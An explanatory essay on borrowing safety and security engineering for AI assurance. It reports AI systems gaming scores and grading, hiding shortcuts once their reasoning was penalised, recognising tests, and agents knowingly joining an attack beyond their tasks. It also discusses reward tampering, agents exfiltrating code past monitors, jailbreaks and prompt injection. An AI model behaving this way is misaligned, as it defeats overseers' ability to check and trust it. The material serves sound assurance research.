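Developers have started to give security more space. Qi and colleagues found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times in one 2023 report on a language model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate parts for misuse (including resistance to jailbreaks) and loss of control (including cheating and overreach by the model). Both parts include threat models, so at least one large developer applies threat modeling, a security practice, to the model itself.

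### Yudkowsky's case for a security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, wants AI safety to borrow its way of thinking from security. *AI safety mindset*, an entry on the explanatory site Arbital, sets out the case. Most engineers think about how to make something work, while people with a security mindset think about how it could fail. The security expert Bruce Schneier gives the example of SmartWater, a liquid that marks valuables to show who owns them. The obvious use is to paint it on your own valuables, but Schneier thought of painting it on somebody else's and calling the police.

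Yudkowsky expresses the difference loosely in logical terms. An ordinary engineer has to find a design d that works. A security engineer has to find one that withstands every attack a that an opponent can think of:

Ordinary engineering: ∃d (d works)

Security engineering: ∃d ∀a (d withstands a)

The words "every attack" make the security engineer's task harder and success harder to confirm, because a thousand failed attacks don't rule out a better one. Yudkowsky imagines a program that checks a password and answers only "Yep" or "Nope". Its builder proves that a wrong password never gets a "Yep" and puts the machine in a fortress. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover timing. The program compares the passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. An attacker who measures the delays can find the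 password one character at a time. For a password of twenty lower-case letters, this takes at most 520 different guesses, repeated enough times to average out other delays, instead of up to 2 × 10²⁸.

Designers of AI systems can make the same kind of mistake about goals. AIXI, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter, chooses actions to maximise a reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would control the signal and use it to train the system. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal itself. Yudkowsky stresses that AIXI would then be doing what its design specifies, not malfunctioning. The plant's agent could do something similar on a smaller scale if its score depended on the number of alarms, since disconnecting an alarm would improve the score as much as fixing a fault.

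Yudkowsky also wants developers to fix flaws that look too exotic to matter. If NASA engineers found that a space probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up, they would fix it even if the planets could not line up during the mission. By this standard, the reactor's supplier should fix the safety controller so that the sequence of readings no longer freezes it, even though by chance the sequence would burst the vessel only once in ten million years.

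Yudkowsky's most important advice is to avoid creating an adversary: "The winning move is not to play." This has no close counterpart at the reactor, because the owner can't choose who attacks the plant, while developers can choose what kind of AI to build. The first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt people or disable their other safeguards. A concrete bunker full of explosives might be a sensible backup, but Yudkowsky doubts that people could contain a system far more intelligent than themselves, partly because it could manipulate anyone who talked to it.

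Yudkowsky checks for a hidden adversary by asking whether an AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. An agent that cared only about production would fail this test, because with unlimited power it would prevent every shutdown. Yudkowsky would have its developers change the design rather than rely on the agent being unable to reach the safety controller.

### How optimisation finds flaws without hostile intent

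Much of this argument doesn't require a hostile AI. Training searches for a model that scores well, and an agent making a plan searches for actions that score well. If the score contains a mistake, a sufficiently powerful search will probably find it.

Suppose one strategy in a million gets the top score by exploiting a mistake in how developers measure success. If a search tries n strategies at random and keeps the best, the chance that it ends up with the faulty one is:

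P = 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

| Strategies tried | Chance of choosing the faulty one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A flaw that is negligible in a weak search is almost certain to matter in a strong one. Someone who tests a thousand strategies and finds no problem learns very little about what a search through ten million would find.

But real training doesn't choose strategies at random. The usual method, gradient descent, changes a model in many small steps, each of which should improve the score slightly. Training may never come near the faulty strategy, or it may go almost straight there if every step in that direction improves the score. The calculation therefore shows why more optimisation can be dangerous, but not how often it will be.

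A commenter on the Arbital page objects that Yudkowsky combines two different problems. In the first, developers optimise a system for X, get X, and find that they don't like it. In the second, they optimise for X and get a system that pursues Y instead. The commenter thinks most serious people would accept that the second problem is real, but not that it resembles defending a computer against an intelligent attacker. A reply gives human evolution as an example of the second problem. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people have no explicit drive to do so and need training to understand the idea. The reply adds that an advanced system pursuing Y may deliberately pretend to pursue X. Developers would then have to look for evidence while the system worked to hide it, which does resemble a security problem.

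Another concern in the comments is that researchers who concentrate on exotic flaws have less time for obvious ones, such as a control method that makes an AI system 100 times as expensive to run. Nobody would use that method, however secure it was. One commenter suggests that AI researchers should first find approaches that might work at all, as early cryptographers had to, and become stricter later. This is reasonable advice while failures do little harm, but it assumes that developers will know when to become stricter.

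### Whether training is an adversary

Quintin Pope works on AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims people intend, and is much more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Pope objects that training isn't an adversary. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon become almost useless, because attackers will concentrate on the remaining 1%. But a training method that produces a well-behaved model 99% of the time will keep doing so, because gradient descent doesn't search for ways around it. Pope adds that most fields manage without a security mindset, and that it would be a terrible way to raise children.

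Pope also distinguishes what a system does from what it wants. Water runs downhill, but it doesn't dig out the bed of a lake so that it can sink further. Similarly, developers can train a model to predict text without making it want text that is easy to predict. Pope accepts that users attack models, but notes that ChatGPT, then fairly new, did not try to jailbreak itself. Some inputs might corrupt any model, just as torture might make any person act badly. Pope thinks it is enough if the model tries to avoid such inputs, as a person would try to avoid torture.

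A critic replied that the important question is whether a system can "think back", meaning reason about people's plans for it and respond. Most software can't, but an intelligent AI could. Pope agreed that a misaligned model would think back, and that people dealing with one would need a security mindset. But the mathematical laws of training would not, so the people designing the training would not face an opponent.

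The critic accepted that as well, which narrowed the disagreement to the choice of training data and scoring rule. The critic believes most choices would produce a misaligned model, so developers should look for flaws in their plans as an attacker would, before they start training. Pope believes good choices are easier to find, and argues that learning first from a vast amount of human writing helps models generalise from limited instructions as people intended instead of exploiting loopholes.

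The remaining question is largely about a failure rate, namely how often ordinary training produces an opponent. Pope is right that this rate won't rise in response to the developers' precautions. But 99% is a modest standard for something so serious. A failure rate of one in 100 is five times that of the reactor's shutdown, and if a supplier installed copies of one faulty model at a thousand plants, all of them would have the same fault. Unlike a corroded valve, the model might also interfere with attempts to correct it.

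### What would favour each side

Researchers could test whether an agent thinks back by changing a safeguard and watching where its behaviour changes. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 5% of its tasks. The researchers install a monitor that covers half of the types of task and tell the agent which half, but do no further training. These invented results would mean different things:

| Result | Shortcuts in monitored tasks | Shortcuts in unmonitored tasks |
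|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't respond | 5% | 5% |
| The agent takes the news as a reminder of the rules | 2% | 2% |
| The agent responds to the monitor | 1% | 9% |

The last result would support Yudkowsky, especially if the gap between the columns grew as models became more capable and was present in models whose training developers had good reason to trust. Pope's view would gain support if the gap stayed close to zero in more capable models and training against one kind of shortcut also reduced the others. But an agent that recognised the experiment as a test might behave well in both halves, so a small gap would be weaker evidence than a large one.

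Researchers can also study where bad behaviour comes from. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Pope's optimism would be hard to maintain if such measurements showed misaligned traits spreading under a wide range of sensible rewards. If the traits spread only under rewards with identifiable mistakes, developers could treat misalignment more like an ordinary design fault.

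Some evidence favours Pope's emphasis on what models learn from people. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties of the company's Gemini models seemed to come from early training on text and from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates chosen examples. Reinforcement learning and other stages seemed to matter less. The researchers had not expected this result, and they warn that it may not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini.

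### Evidence from 2026

An accident in one of Google's training runs shows how optimisation can make a model harder to supervise without any intent to deceive. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the working notes it produces before an answer. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

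Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to the frequency of words related to cheating, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the change would look like this:

| For every 100 shortcuts at the start | Start | End |
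|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Anyone who judged the model by its words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

A simple explanation is that the model was penalized when it wrote about taking a shortcut but not when it took one silently, so training made silence more common. The model didn't have to plan this or understand that anyone was reading. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the frequency of such words stayed roughly constant, which supports this explanation. At the reactor, the nearest equivalent is a screen that shows 180 when the trip temperature is 280. It would mislead the operators equally whether an intruder or a design mistake caused it.

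The Google run therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that optimisation exploits flaws in a measurement, but it isn't evidence that a model reasoned about how to counter its overseers. Pope could fairly answer that people designed a bad penalty and can stop using it. Google similarly cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

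METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives stronger evidence of intent. It found that OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company, apparently mainly to learn how an evaluation scored them, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Pope's observation about the early ChatGPT doesn't extend to agents like these, which knowingly crossed a limit in pursuit of a goal. A security engineer would call that a deliberate act. But the goal seems to have been a better score, and they needn't have wished to harm the company to pursue it. Optimisation for the score may have given them that goal, and their own reasoning explains how they acted on it.

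The reactor's owner can therefore treat the agent as a possible opponent without deciding whether it is malicious. An agent that would change the trip temperature to improve its score is as dangerous as one trying to burst the vessel, and the key switch should be on "run" in either case. The motive matters more to the developer, who has to find out what in training caused the behaviour and whether other copies of the model will do the same.

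## What safety engineering offers AI assurance

Before connecting an AI agent to a reactor, the reactor's owner has to find out what could go wrong, limit the possible damage, test the combined system and persuade someone independent that it is safe enough. Safety engineers have methods for all these tasks, but they developed those methods for equipment whose workings they understood.

### Finding hazards with STPA

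The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that these frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, but no systematic way of finding hazards. Experts in a workshop may well think of the right hazards, but it is hard to check afterwards what they missed.

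Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that helps researchers inside an AI company. The agent plans and runs experiments, reads and changes confidential code, and uses the web. Nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for such an agent in 2025. They argued that safeguards around the agent could stop it from sending code to outsiders even if it tried.

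Mylius took the same threat through the usual steps, from losses to the scenarios that could cause them. The system was the whole company, including the agent's users, the automated monitors, a human auditor and the team that maintains the safeguards. Mylius listed six losses, such as stolen research and legal trouble, and identified 18 hazards. The analysis then followed one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside, and explored four of the unsafe actions that could lead to it:

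| Unsafe action | Why it might happen |
|---|---|
| The team shuts the agent down too late after an attempted theft | Managers want to finish urgent research, and security staff lack the authority to overrule them |
| A reset leaves the agent with information it should have lost | The reset has a bug, and nobody checks that it worked |
| The auditor approves harmful work | The agent has persuaded the auditor, and nobody reviews the auditor's decisions |
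| The agent uses its permitted file access for something other than its task | The designers assumed that it never would |

Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius found several causes that a fuller version would need to address. The best example is the late shutdown, in which the monitors detect the attempted theft but the people who receive the warning don't act in time. Testing the monitors, however thoroughly, would not reveal this problem. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites similar results from other researchers, who applied STPA to a system for monitoring prescription drugs and to face recognition in criminal justice, and in both cases found new hazards in how people and institutions used the system.

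Mylius worked from a published description rather than a running system, and left out everything that happens before the company starts using the agent. The study doesn't show that STPA is better than other systematic methods, and Mylius doesn't claim that it is. It also doesn't estimate whether a late shutdown is more likely than an auditor being persuaded. Mylius argues that there is so little data on such failures that expert judgement may be the best guide available.

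Cost is another common objection. In a Google pilot on the reliability of its online services, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Had Google known about these earlier, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius recommends a similar pilot at AI companies, in which one or two people analyse a single threat, record their hours and compare their results with the company's existing list of hazards. No such comparison is available yet.

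### Trusting the guard instead of the model

Once the owner knows the hazards, engineers have to design against them. They can try to make the model itself trustworthy through training and built-in filters ("safe AI"), or they can design the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes do little harm ("safe use of AI"). Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who use these terms in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, urge developers and regulators to concentrate on safe use.

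The argument starts from the limits of testing. Nobody can test an aircraft computer for long enough to show that it fails only once in a billion hours. Aviation achieves such rates because engineers understand why the software works and use tests to support that understanding. Nobody understands a trained model as well. Developers hope that a model that handles its training examples correctly will also handle similar cases, but they have no strong guarantee that it will.

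Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat the model as an untrusted part and surround it with guards. A guard is a simpler component that checks the model's actions while the system is running and overrides dangerous ones. Engineers can understand a simple guard thoroughly, which lets them make strong claims about the whole system while assuming little about the model. For example, if an AI system flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can check the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can take over at the boundary. The engineers who build the navigation and guidance systems don't need to know how the AI chooses its route.

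A self-driving car is harder to guard, because the guard has to locate pedestrians, and recognising them usually takes AI. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian walking with a bicycle. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and so never determined which way she was going. A guard that used the same software would have had the same problem.

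Engineers can give the guard a separate perception system with a different design and different training data. If each system misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and they fail independently, both will miss only one in 100 million. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that nobody can demonstrate this independence, because some scenes are difficult for any system. If one miss in ten has a shared cause, the same share as for the reactor's valves, both systems will miss about one pedestrian in 100,000. The second system would still be useful, but the joint miss rate would be a thousand times higher than with independent failures.

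### A narrow controller and a general-purpose agent

Guards work best when the AI performs one task and engineers can measure the danger. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an AI system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. If hydrogen leaks in a confined space, the system estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, so operators can act before it reaches a flammable concentration. If they don't, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves at the flammable limit, regardless of the AI's forecast.

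No public data existed for the relevant room on a ship, so Flehmig and colleagues tested the system on experiments in an open-ended channel. The average error in predicted concentration was slightly less than twice the sensors' margin of error. The forecasts might be worse on a real ship, but the shutdown would still work.

The reactor's owner can guard against an agent that adjusts the cooling in much the same way. Whatever the agent's motives or skill, the safety controller shuts the feed valves at 180 °C, keeps them shut below 130 °C after a stoppage, and rejects changes while its key is on "run".

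But the agent's performance still matters even with this guard. Suppose the agent's adjustments make the temperature run high once a year instead of once in ten years. The shutdown fails one time in 500, so the vessel will burst about once in 500 years, eight times as often as the owner agreed to accept. The target is met only if the temperature runs high no more than once in eight years. The owner therefore needs an early warning that the agent is doing badly. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking lesser violations, such as how often a self-driving car comes within a metre of a pedestrian. At the reactor, the engineers could count how often the temperature exceeds 165 °C.

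Suppose the same agent also answers email, writes software and orders spare parts. The guard can compare a temperature with 180, but no threshold distinguishes a harmless email from one that persuades a contractor to leave the key on "program". A filter that blocked every message about the key would also block reminders to turn it back. The agent can even do harm by answering correctly, for example if somebody asks for help with a weapon.

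Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct behaviour is hard to specify and check for agents like this. Conventional software can check some of the agent's work, such as whether an order exceeds a spending limit. They expect another AI system to check much of the rest, and somebody then has to establish that this second system is trustworthy.

Experience in aviation also suggests that specifying a guard may be harder than building it. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to build a system to its specification. They trace accidents involving these systems to requirements that did not deal with a hazard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not allowed for the failure of a single sensor.

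Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers should stop trying to align AI models. That is reasonable advice for the reactor's cooling, where a good guard makes the agent's aims much less important. It goes too far for an agent that writes email, because a guard can check less of that agent's work and more therefore depends on the model. Their longer 2024 report finds merit in both approaches. Their criticism of companies for the opposite mistake is more convincing. In the AI safety frameworks they examined in 2024, they found only weak forms of assurance, such as having testers try to provoke bad behaviour and then adjusting the same model.

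The reactor's owner can avoid some of the difficulty by using two agents, one that adjusts the cooling but cannot send messages, and another that answers email but has no access to the plant. An email could still mislead a contractor, but a confusing one could no longer make the first agent turn off the cooling.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and that each test is an independent random sample of real use. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is:

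(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

If p is large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. To find the highest p that is still plausible, engineers usually ask when that luck would have only a 5% chance:

e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the 3/n rule behind the 1,200 simulated emergencies for the reactor's shutdown. A consumer AI system might need a much lower failure probability, because people use it so often:

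| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Failures the bound permits in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not a forecast of it. A system that passes all 10,000 tests may never fail in use, but the tests can't rule out 30,000 failures. That many failures might be acceptable if each is a clumsy translation, but not if each could kill somebody. A single failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the bound to 4.7 × 10⁻⁴.

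Engineers of conventional systems can draw stronger conclusions from their tests because they also know how the system works. Without such knowledge, n hours without a failure give only about even odds of another n. But if engineers have examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that the same n hours make another 10n failure-free hours likely. An aircraft maker could then test for 10,000 hours to support the first 100,000 hours of flying, and use that experience to support the next period. Nobody can examine a large AI model in this way, so its developers have to rely much more on tests. They also need new tests after retraining.

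The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that testers must draw cases at random from the real mix of situations. This is difficult for a general-purpose model, because people find new uses for it after release. Suppose 1% of real use is in a language the testers left out, and the system fails one time in ten in that language. That alone would cause 100,000 failures in 100 million uses, more than three times the limit inferred from the 10,000 clean tests.

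A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them breaks the assumption more seriously. If it recognises 9,000 of the 10,000 tests and passes them only for that reason, just 1,000 tests provide evidence about real use. The bound then rises to 3 × 10⁻³, or 300,000 failures. If the model recognises every test, the clean record provides no bound, and more tests of the same kind won't help. Developers can make recognition harder by building tests from real requests, but they may not know how many tests the model still recognises. The reactor's engineers don't have this problem, because they can read the safety controller's program and confirm that it treats a simulated 181 °C exactly like a real one.

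### Safety cases for frontier AI

Somebody has to combine the hazard analysis, the guards and the test results into an argument that the system is safe enough. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for such arguments about advanced AI, with four categories. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that strong safeguards would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. For the reactor's agent, the owner would probably rely on safeguards, since almost any agent that can turn off the cooling can do harm.

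*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) justifies borrowing safety cases by citing their use in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute has published several sketches of them.

Mylius shows how STPA could provide the structure. The top claim, that the system is safe to use in a given setting, depends on preventing each loss. Preventing a loss depends on preventing the hazards that lead to it, and so on down to individual scenarios and the evidence that they are prevented. If an incident disproves an assumption, for example that the auditor can't be persuaded, engineers can trace which claims depended on it.

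### Whether the argument starts too late

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without enough of the method behind it. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they start developing a system, and maintain it until they take the system out of service. Most proposals for frontier AI instead justify releasing a model that already exists, mainly on the grounds that tests have found nothing too dangerous. Clymer and colleagues, for example, focus on deployment decisions.

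Feakins and colleagues compare this with calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash during testing. Manufacturers do test aircraft, for instance to see what a bird strike does to a propeller, but they also rely on a long series of design decisions that make a crash unlikely. AI developers make similar decisions early on, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people cannot read. By the time a model is ready for release, changing either decision might mean retraining it.

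They recommend that developers keep a hazard log, which records each hazard and the work to reduce it. In their example safety case, the top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazards they examine are a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims and a model that can help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer must supply evidence from development, release and the period afterwards.

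Somebody must also accept the risk that remains. Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research used training to reduce scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims it was not given, from over 10% to under 1%. In an established industry, the person responsible for the risk would have to decide whether to accept what remains or pay for more protection. If the model may recognise when it is being tested, that person would also have to ask whether the measured rate is accurate.

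The existing approach has a good defence. Somebody has to decide whether to release each model, and tests of the finished model are the most direct evidence for that decision. A careful development process is also weaker evidence for AI than for aircraft, because developers can't reliably predict how a training decision will affect behaviour. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that existing proposals include monitoring after release, and that Clymer and colleagues say their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues' own example is an outline supported by published research, and they have not used it to assure a real model.

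But a safety case that starts at public release can come too late. The research agent that Mylius analysed already has access to secret code inside the company, where it could do serious harm before any customer uses it. At a minimum, developers need a safety case before they start using a model internally.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, prefers that companies mainly publish risk reports rather than safety cases (*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, 2025). A risk report collects the evidence about how likely a company is to cause a catastrophe now or in the near future, and discusses the biggest problems with its precautions. Greenblatt expects that an emphasis on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws would not be enough to provoke strong action. Employees who have to argue that a model is safe may also be less likely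 to look for evidence that it isn't.

Safety engineers recognise this danger. Feakins and colleagues call it "paper safety" and cite the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. They propose collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so that the safety case reports what engineers found instead of defending a decision managers have already made. That would help, but the Nimrod's operators belonged to a tradition with decades of experience of safety cases, so experience alone is not enough to prevent it.

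The two proposals are compatible. Greenblatt suggests that a company could include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise, and that it should admit when it can no longer make a convincing one. The reactor's owner could ask for both documents and have somebody who gains nothing from the sale write the risk report.

### Functional-safety standards for AI

An engineer who wants to use AI near a safety function has some official guidance but few requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, is a technical report from IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). India has adopted the same text as Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). ISO and IEC observe in it that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and that some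 forbid it. They suggest classifying an AI system partly by how people use it:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety equipment and can make decisions | A model decides when to shut the feed valves |
| A2 | Works in the safety equipment but makes no decisions | A model looks for signs that a valve is sticking |
| B1, B2 | Helps only during development | A model helps to write the safety controller's program |
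| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An agent's adjustments change how often the temperature runs high |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | A model forecasts sales |

ISO and IEC also divide AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure Class I with existing standards and Class II with additional methods. ISO and IEC knew of no adequate methods for Class III when they published the document. Deep learning models usually fall into Class II or III. Engineers may use any class at level D, because the safety function does not depend on the AI. At every other level, they have no recognised way to assure a Class III model.

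The boundary between levels C and D is therefore important. Flehmig and colleagues put their hydrogen forecaster at level D because the emergency shutdown works independently of it. But they designed the forecaster to help operators avoid the shutdown, and the Bureau of Indian Standards illustrates level C with an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, so the forecaster seems closer to C. The reactor's agent clearly belongs at level C. If it uses a Class III language model, the owner can't rely on TR 5469 for a method of assuring it.

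ISO and IEC are preparing a successor to TR 5469, called TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. They plan to cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI tools for developing safety functions. They will also give general advice on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The comment period for the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as under development, so TR 5469 remains the current document.

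Carmakers already have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of an AI system that estimates a battery's charge, explains how it extends two existing car standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers hardware and systematic faults, and ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even without a fault, such as a camera system that can't recognise an obstacle. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers give the AI system its own safety requirements and revise them together with the requirements for the whole vehicle as they learn what the AI can do.

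## What security engineering offers AI assurance

An outsider who wants the reactor's agent to misbehave will look for whatever its safeguards and tests have missed. Security engineers prepare for this by stating who might attack, matching the protection to what that attacker can do, trying to break the protection themselves, and planning how to detect and repair a breach.

### Stating who attacks

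Lin and colleagues describe a security problem by its asset, its adversary and the vulnerability that the adversary can use. One AI system can have several of each. For the reactor's agent, a threat model might begin like this:

| Asset | Adversary | Where the adversary gets in |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that training produced | A foreign intelligence service | The developer's network |
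| The model's refusals | An employee at the plant | The agent's own chat window |
| The agent's actions | An outsider | A supplier's document that the agent reads |

The second row is a jailbreak. The third is a prompt injection, in which someone other than the user hides instructions in material the agent processes. The two need different defences. Checking the employee's identity may discourage a jailbreak, but it does nothing against an injection, because the employee who asks the agent to read the document is honest.

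A threat model must also state what the attacker knows. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers who have the whole model, attackers who see the scores it assigns to possible answers, and attackers who see only the answers. In all three cases, they assume the attacker has plenty of computing power. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could defeat it in 24 hours, since many attackers can rent such a cluster.

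### Grading the protection of model weights

The best-known grading scheme for AI, from the American research organisation RAND (2024), covers theft of the weights. RAND concentrated on weights because they are expensive to produce and cheap to abuse. The computing to train GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while generating 750 words with such a model cost less than half a cent. A thief pays only to run the model, and can do so without anyone monitoring its use.

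RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including hacking, bribery and armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. It then defined five security levels, one for each class. These levels are abbreviated SL, like those in IEC 62443, but the numbers do not correspond.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Some of the protection it adds |
|---|---|---|
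| RAND SL1 | Amateur attempts | A second proof of identity at login, basic staff training |
| RAND SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access |
| RAND SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| RAND SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
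| RAND SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another, so a developer can't offset a careless hiring process with better encryption. The levels therefore avoid the weakness of the averaged security index, which would have let the reactor's owner treat a firewall and an encrypted recipe as interchangeable.

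RAND's security levels are a judgement, and the experts agreed on them less as the attackers became more capable. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. For the most capable attackers, some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some would also limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

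In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve because some of the equipment it required did not exist. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published the first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Data centre builders can now design to that standard, though its publication doesn't show that anyone can meet it.

In RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the scheme to research secrets, defining five similar levels for techniques that improve AI systems. These techniques are harder to guard than weights because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. The main protection is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it, which makes ordinary research harder. The report leaves each organisation to decide which secrets need which level.

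### How a developer uses the levels

When RAND wrote its report, developers' safety frameworks often named the attackers a model needed protection from but contained no concrete plans for stopping them. RAND offered its levels as a rough blueprint, and Anthropic has since used them in its framework.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required specific protections at each level of capability and committed the company to pausing development if it could not put them in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI policy, Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them. GovAI gives a RAND security level as an example. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's recommendations to the industry include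 RAND SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own existing safeguards stay in place, and its security must now cover insider threats. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, still separates the recommendations for the industry from the company's own roadmap and risk reports.

Asking every company to meet a common security level makes some sense. If two companies have equally dangerous models, a thief will go to the one with weaker protection, so the other's expensive security prevents little harm. This argument is weaker for a company whose model is ahead of the rest, because a thief can't get the same thing elsewhere. In both cases, the level a company recommends to everyone is a goal, and outsiders still need to know what level the company itself has achieved. The reactor's owner would not accept "we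 recommend SL 3" from a supplier as evidence about a controller.

RAND's levels also don't cover the second and third rows of the agent's threat model. A developer could keep its weights on an isolated network with eight layers of security and still sell access to a model that follows hidden instructions.

### Why an average failure rate misleads

Suppose that the agent has read 10,000 supplier documents in tests without obeying a hidden command. The 3/n bound still allows a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and suppose that this is the true rate for each attempt. If hidden commands reach the plant only now and then, say ten times a year, the agent will obey one about every 330 years. That sounds excellent. But an attacker who can make 10,000 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability:

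1 − (1 − 3 × 10⁻⁴)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e⁻³ = 95%

At one attempt every eight seconds, this takes less than a day. Even 1,000 attempts would give the attacker a 26% chance.

An attacker who learns from unsuccessful attempts needs far fewer attempts. Suppose each unsuccessful attempt raises the next one's chance of success by 3 × 10⁻⁴, so that the tenth attempt succeeds with probability 3 × 10⁻³. The attacker then has a 95% chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts. Once an attempt has worked, the attacker can repeat it until somebody fixes the flaw, while the failure rate in the developer's test report stays at 3 × 10⁻⁴.

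### Testing with attackers who know the defence

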